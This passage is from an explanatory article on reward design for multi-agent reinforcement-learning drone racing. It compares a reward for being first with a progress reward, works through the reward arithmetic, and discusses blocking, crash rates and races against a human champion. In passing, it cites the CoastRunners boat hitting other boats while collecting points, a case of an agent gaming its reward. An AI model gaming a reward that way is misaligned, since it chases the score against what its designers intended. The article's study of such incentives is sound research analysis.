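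Changing only two reward weights made the same kind of agent noticeably more aggressive or more timid. Muslimani and colleagues changed both weights together, so we can't separate the effect of rewarding a better position from the effect of nearly removing the collision penalty. They also picked the most aggressive or most timid policies from each training run, which probably exaggerates the difference. The aggressive agents collided more but didn't place significantly better, perhaps because heavy contact can spin the agent's own car as well as its rival's.

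## Drone racing: pay for being first against pay for progress

A racing drone usually can't bump a rival and keep going, as the aggressive Gran Turismo agents could, because hitting another drone or a gate frame tends to end its race. Two research teams have taught drones to race each other through gates using very different rewards. In work from December 2025, Antonio Loquercio's team at the University of Pennsylvania rewarded drones mainly for being first. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded them mainly for progress, with a very small extra reward for their place in the race. Both teams' drones were fast and also learned to block.

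### Ten points for first, five for second

In the Pennsylvania races, two palm-sized drones fly laps through a series of gates. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate before its rival, 5 for passing it second, and 50 for completing a lap first. It receives small penalties for crashing and control effort. It earns nothing for speed itself or for getting closer to a gate.

This reward, which Loquercio's team calls sparse, is far less sparse than a reward for the winner alone. A lap has six gate passes and takes about 5 seconds, so a drone receives a reward roughly once a second. The agent in the Formula 1 simulation receives its "dense" reward once per lap, or about every 93 seconds. The labels differ because the Formula 1 agent makes one decision per lap, while a drone makes many between gates.

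A drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points, and one that follows earns 6 × 5 = 30. Each drone gets at least 5 points for every gate it passes, whatever its rival does, and the leader's other 80 points depend on being first.

The 5 points give a drone that is behind a reason to stay in the race. Suppose that it can try a risky pass, which either puts it in front for good or makes it crash. Ignoring the crash penalty, the pass is worth trying only if

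chance of success × 110 > 30

which means a chance above 27%. If second place earned nothing, the drone should try the pass however slim its chances.

The 5 points do much less to protect the rival. Two evenly matched drones that each lead half the laps average 70 points a lap, but a drone whose rival has crashed gets 110. The rival's crash is therefore worth 40 points for each remaining lap, and an aggressive manoeuvre pays if

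40 × chance that the rival crashes > 70 × chance that the drone itself crashes

So the manoeuvre is worthwhile if the rival is more than 1.75 times as likely to crash as the drone attempting it. This is a strong motive to interfere, even though the game isn't constant-sum. Two drones earn 140 points a lap between them and a lone survivor earns 110, but the 30-point drop comes entirely out of the crashed drone's reward.

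### Changing the reward and the rival separately

Loquercio's team compared these drones with three other kinds. Two trained alone, one on a dense reward for progress towards the next gate and the other on a sparse reward for passing gates. The third trained against a rival on the progress reward plus a term for overtaking. These comparisons help to separate the effect of how often the reward arrives from the effect of whether it depends on a rival. Most of the experiments described so far changed both or neither.

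The drones that trained alone first flew alone, making fifty attempts at three laps on each track.

| Track | Progress reward: average lap | Attempts completed | Gate reward: average lap | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | No lap completed | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex track | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
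| Complex track with obstacles | No lap completed | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

The progress reward produced laps about 10% shorter on open tracks but failed completely on tracks with obstacles. Loquercio's team explains that it discourages a drone from moving away from the gate, which the drone must do to get around an obstacle.

However, progress is the change in a potential, so apart from discounting, a drone that backs off earns the lost points back when it returns. But it has to lose those points before it can discover what is beyond the obstacle, while a drone that flies straight into the obstacle keeps the points for the metres it covered before the crash. The problem is probably that the good route is hard to find, rather than poorly rewarded.

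The team then raced all four kinds against each other in simulation, running fifty races per pairing on each of the four tracks. The drones that had competed for the sparse reward won 91.17% of their races on average.

This average makes the competitive drones look somewhat better than they were, because five of the twelve pairings took place on obstacle courses against drones that could not reliably finish there. Even if the competitive drones won all of those races, they must have averaged about 85% in the other seven pairings, which is still very good. They beat the progress-trained drone in all 50 races on the open figure of eight, where it completed every attempt when flying alone, and in 42 races on the open complex track.

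Their weakest results, also on the open figure of eight, were 62% against the drone that trained alone on gate rewards and 66% against the one with the overtaking term. Loquercio's team says these rivals often flew into the competitive drone or behaved erratically.

Competition itself seems to have helped. The drone that trained alone on gate rewards never completed an attempt on the complex track with obstacles, while the one that trained against a rival could fly it. The team says the two set-ups differ only in the number of drones, although the points for being first are also meaningless without a rival.

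But adding an overtaking reward to the progress reward did not help. Drones trained with both often lost more races than those trained on progress alone, and they still failed around obstacles. The team suspects that two dense reward terms are hard to balance.

An earlier student project by a member of the team shows how delicate that balance is. Pasumarti (2025), in *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a drone 0.5 points per metre of progress and, at each of 50 steps a second, a competition term of

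tanh(0.1 × lead in metres)

which is about 0.1 for a lead of 1 metre. Holding that lead therefore earns about 5 points a second, as much as the drone earns from progress by flying at 10 metres per second. Like the gap reward in Formula 1, this term counts the same lead again at every step.

Pasumarti's best drone kept its advantage after 4 of 8 overtakes, but its fastest lap was 7.65 seconds, compared with 6.92 for the opponent's policy flying alone. Pasumarti also tried a sparse competition term, worth one point for reaching a gate ahead of the rival, and that drone never overtook. This result is weak evidence about sparse rewards, because the drone's neural network had no memory of earlier moments, and networks without memory never overtook with the dense term either.

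### Speed and blocking in the same drone

Rewarding a drone for being first seems to have made it fly faster than rewarding it for progress did, judging by average speeds and the 42 wins out of 50. On the complex track, a competitive drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against a competitive opponent, while the progress-trained drone averaged 5.0 when flying alone. A higher average speed doesn't always mean a shorter lap time, since a drone can fly faster along a longer path.

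The extra speed depended partly on having an opponent. After its opponent crashed, the drone's average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second and its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7. It passed the last gate at 5.4 metres per second instead of 8.3. Slowing down makes sense under this reward, because a lone drone will be first at every remaining gate as long as it doesn't crash, but a designer who wants the fastest possible laps would see it as a fault.

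The drones also learned to get in each other's way. In one race with real drones, the leader was only slightly ahead and flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing the follower to the outside, where it hit the frame. In *Mastering the Art of the Game*, an article from NCSA, the US supercomputing centre whose machines the team used, Loquercio describes this as defensive blocking. He also describes smooth overtaking that usually avoids contact. He credits these tactics to the combination of the sparse reward and "conditioning the reward on beating the opponent".

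The experiments don't show which of the two features mattered more for blocking. One filmed block isn't enough to estimate how often the drones blocked rivals, and the drones that trained alone aren't a useful comparison because they never had a rival to respond to.

The drone race counts against treating speed and interference as alternatives. Fieni and colleagues reject a pure winner reward partly because it supposedly makes agents concentrate on interfering. In the drone race, a reward mostly for being first produced a drone that flew faster and also blocked. The agent in the push-or-block example had to choose one tactic for the whole race, but a drone can fly at full speed for most of a lap and defend at a single gate.

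All three training runs produced very competitive drones, although the rewards varied more than they did for the progress-trained drone and the two learners took turns being ahead. We would expect some of this variation whenever two drones learn at once, whatever their reward.

### From simulation to real drones

The competitive drones also adapted better to real flight. On the figure of eight, their average speed in reality differed from simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the progress-trained drones, and they crashed less. Only the competitive drones completed the real track with obstacles.

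The results are less clear in head-to-head races between real drones. Each pairing raced three times on the figure of eight. The competitive drone beat the progress-trained one, but their average win rates over all opponents were equal because the competitive drone drew all three races against the drone with the overtaking term. In those races, it crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the central gate.

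The drone with the overtaking term had adapted poorly to real flight and lost to its other opponents. But it flew in ways that the competitive drone had not encountered in training, which apparently made the competitive drone crash. It exploited this weakness by accident, unlike the wrestling adversaries, which learned to exploit weaknesses of this kind.

Three races are too few to show reliably which drone is better. If two drones are equally good and there are no draws, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. On the complex track, the competitive drone won two of three races against the progress-trained one, and the third was a draw after a collision.

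### Progress plus a hundredth of a point

Geles and colleagues, at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, trained larger drones to race in groups of four on a 75-metre track with seven gates. A drone receives a reward 50 times a second:

reward = progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + ranking reward

| Part | Amount at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | 1 point per metre gained towards the next gate |
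| Rotation penalty | 0.005 × rate of rotation |
| Proximity penalty | (0.01 × speed + 1) × e^(−7x), if the nearest rival is less than 20 cm away |
| Ranking reward | 0.01 × (N − place + 1) ÷ N |

N is the number of drones in the race. The value x rises with distance to the nearest rival, from 0 at 10 cm, where the simulator counts a collision, to 1 at 20 cm. A drone loses at least 1 point in a collision, which usually ends its race. The penalty for hitting a wall or another drone increases with speed, and the penalty for hitting a gate increases the further the drone is off target.

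The ranking reward is much smaller than the reward for progress. A drone that completes the track in 4.96 seconds averages 15.1 metres per second, so it earns about 0.30 points for progress at each step. In a race of four, first place earns 0.01 points per step and last place earns 0.0025. Moving up one place adds 0.0025 points per step, less than 1% of the reward for progress.

Holding one place for a second is worth 50 × 0.0025 = 0.125 points, as much as flying 0.125 metres per second faster. That extra speed would save about 0.04 seconds on a 4.96-second lap, so a drone should give up at most that much lap time to hold a place.

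The ranking reward also changes only when drones swap places, whereas GT Sophy's passing term rewards the agent for every metre it gains on a nearby rival.

A rival's crash is worth very little under this reward. The discount factor of 0.985 per step halves the value of a reward for every 0.9 seconds of delay. The progress that a drone can still expect is then worth

0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.985) = 20 points

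and the drone loses all of it by crashing, as well as the point or so for the collision. In an even race between two drones, getting rid of the rival raises the average ranking reward from 0.0075 to 0.01 per step. That is worth 0.0025 ÷ 0.015, or about 0.17 points. An aggressive manoeuvre would pay only if the rival were more than 100 times as likely to crash as the drone itself. Under the Pennsylvania reward, the figure was 1.75.

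Geles and colleagues say their drones still learned to block opponents, and also to yield when overtaking was unsafe. By the calculation above, a block is worthwhile for the ranking reward alone only if it adds almost nothing to the blocking drone's lap time. Such blocks may be common, since a drone already ahead on the best line can defend its place by staying there. The follower is penalized for coming too close, so it has to find another way past.

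The drones that Geles and colleagues trained purely for lap time could not observe their rivals, so we can't tell by comparing the two kinds whether the ranking reward caused the blocking. One of their side experiments suggests we should be cautious about reading motives into such behaviour. Two drones flew in circles, one half a metre above the other, with a reward that encouraged a steady speed of 2.5 metres per second. Lower drones that had trained with simulated air turbulence sped up to escape the wake of the drone above and ended up in front, which an observer might mistake for racing.

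### How close is too close

The proximity penalty rises very steeply. At 15.1 metres per second, it takes these values:

| Distance to nearest rival | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 20 cm or more | Almost nothing |
| 15 cm | 0.03 |
| 12 cm | 0.28 |
| 10 cm | 1.15 |

At 12 cm, the penalty cancels nearly all of the 0.30 points for progress, while at 15 cm it cancels about a tenth. It therefore teaches a drone not to touch its rivals but still lets it fly in front of them. Both drones receive the penalty, whoever caused the close pass, so the designers didn't need rules for assigning blame like those Sony AI wrote.

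To see how much the penalty mattered, Geles and colleagues changed its weight on speed from 0.01 to 0, 0.1 and 1, and raced four copies of the resulting drones against each other. Lower weights made flight faster but riskier. The differences were modest. Average lap times were between 4.95 and 4.99 seconds, and the drones completed between 80% and 95% of the race distance.

This is the one experiment in which Geles and colleagues changed only the reward. The weight affects only the part of the penalty that depends on speed, so the experiment doesn't compare a penalty with no penalty. At a weight of 0, the number that multiplies e^(−7x) falls from 1.15 to 1, so nearly all of the penalty remains. At a weight of 1, that number is about 16. The weight also sets how much a high-speed collision between drones reduces the reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of punishing close passes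 from the effect of punishing crashes.

### Was it the reward or the opponents?

Geles and colleagues' main safety result is a drop in the average crash rate from 77.99%, for drones that had trained alone, to 23.30%. They measured both rates in races between identical copies of a drone and averaged them over races of different sizes, up to eight drones.

The reward can't account for all of this drop. A drone that trained alone also cannot observe its rivals. Its copies all choose the same route, so when four of them race, there is an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. The safer drones had a different reward, information about where the other drones were, and practice racing against them.

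Three other kinds of training help separate these causes. All three let the drone observe its rivals and seem to use the same reward, but the opponents differ. The lap times below come from races that mixed drones from every kind of training, while the completion figures come from races between four identical copies.

| Opponents in training | Average lap in mixed races | Race completed by identical copies |
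|---|---|---|
| Three others, all learning at once | 5.02 s | About 60% |
| Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | About 90% |
| Earlier versions of itself, plus a fixed set of 20 other drones | 4.96 s | About 90% |

Training against different opponents raised completion by about 30 percentage points, apparently with the same reward. Changing the weight of the proximity penalty moved completion by 15 points at most. The choice of training opponents therefore seems to have mattered more than the penalty's weight, at least over the range of weights that Geles and colleagues tried.

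Drones that trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because each had learned its own route. This coordination worked only with their training partners. When a drone raced copies of itself, every copy tried to take the same route.

The fixed set of 20 opponents, which Geles and colleagues call a league, consists of four reckless drones that trained alone and sixteen from groups that learned together. The learner faced league opponents in about a quarter of cases. Practice against them helped most in crowded races, although even drones trained this way completed only 56% of the distance when eight raced at once.

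The design of the neural network also mattered. A version trained against the same league, but with a simpler way of processing information about rivals, performed worse than the drones trained alone. It hit gates more often than it hit other drones.

None of this shows how much the ranking reward and the proximity penalty contributed together. To measure that, the researchers would have to train a drone against the league, let it observe its rivals, and reward it only for its own flying.

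### Winning more often, finishing less often

In the mixed races, the drones that had trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds a lap, 0.03 seconds faster than the league-trained drones. Over three laps, that is a lead of 0.09 seconds, or about 1.4 metres. The drones that had trained alone took first place more often than any other kind, but they crashed out of most of their races. Geles and colleagues point out that if only first place counts, the higher win rate may outweigh the crashes.

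Some made-up results for 100 races show how this can happen.

| | Fast drone | Careful drone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 30 |
| Second | 5 | 35 |
| Third | 0 | 20 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 |
| Crashed | 60 | 10 |
| Score with 1 point for a win only | 35 | 30 |
| Score with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for finishing | 155 | 270 |

If only wins count, crashing is no worse than finishing second, so the fast drone does better. The careful drone does far better when lower places also earn points. The 5 points for second place in the Pennsylvania reward have a similar effect, because a drone can lose them by crashing.

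The drones that won most often had no reward for beating anyone. They were slightly faster, but that probably explains only part of their success. They also never gave way, so a rival had to avoid them or collide with them. They lowered other drones' performance without being rewarded for it, much as the boat in CoastRunners hit other boats while collecting points.

This also makes it harder to infer interference from race results. Collisions between drones caused most of the crashes in these simulations, but the statistics count a collision the same way whether one drone was defending its place or neither had detected the other.

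### Racing a champion

Geles and colleagues also raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. In each race, they recorded how much of the three laps a drone completed before it finished or crashed.

| Race | Learned drones: average completed | Best finish | Schaepper: average completed | Best finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 16.07 s | 100% | 17.11 s |
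| One drone against Schaepper, five races | 100% | 16.28 s | 53% | 17.09 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper, four races | 92% | 16.64 s | 58% | 25.78 s |

The learned drones finished ahead of Schaepper in every race but one, in which two of them collided and Schaepper came second. Schaepper's drone and a learned one made contact in the air once.

From a flying start, Schaepper was nearly as fast as the learned drone, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds against 5.10. Most of the difference came on the first lap, where Schaepper's best time was more than a second slower. After falling behind, Schaepper took bigger risks to catch up and often hit a gate or lost control. Schaepper told the researchers that a poor start often pushes human pilots to take more risks.

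A pilot who cares only about winning has little to lose from a risky pass when behind. The learned drones would lose about 20 points of future progress by crashing, while gaining a place was worth a fraction of a point. They kept similar safety margins whether leading or trailing, as expected under this reward, but training against reckless opponents may also have taught them this caution.

The learned drones also had better information about nearby rivals than Schaepper did, which would help any pilot avoid them. Cameras around the arena gave the learned drones the exact position and speed of every drone, while Schaepper flew by watching onboard video.

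### What a fair comparison would need

The two projects don't show which reward is better. The Pennsylvania drones raced in pairs at about 6 metres per second, and the Zurich ones raced in groups of up to four at about 15. The tracks, opponents and neural networks also differed. A fair test would use the same simulator, drones, network and training opponents for both rewards, let every drone observe its rivals, and apply the same collision penalties.

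The researchers could then train on four rewards:

- Progress only.
- Progress plus the small ranking reward.
- 10 points for reaching a gate first and 5 for reaching it second.
- One reward at the finish for the winner.

They would need to scale each reward with equal care, because a poorly scaled reward can slow learning and make a good design look bad.

Win rates alone would not be enough to compare the results, since a drone can win by flying fast or by holding others up. Geles and colleagues' simulator can already make opponents invisible and impossible to hit, as it does early in training. The researchers could use this to race a fixed rival twice from the same starting position, once against the trained drone and once against a copy that the rival can neither see nor hit. Any difference in the rival's lap times and crashes would come from the trained drone's presence. They could also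 check whether the trained drone flew slower when the rival was real, which would suggest that it blocked the rival deliberately rather than by accident.

This would take many races, but simulated races take little compute, and Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 in one evaluation. If about 23% of rivals crash, reliably detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,100 races against the real drone and another 1,100 against the ghost, for each reward. Repeating the training matters more than adding races, because all the races flown by one trained drone depend on the same training run. Each training run in the Geles study took about 27 hours on a single graphics card, not counting the time to prepare the league, so five runs on each of the four rewards would take about 23 days.
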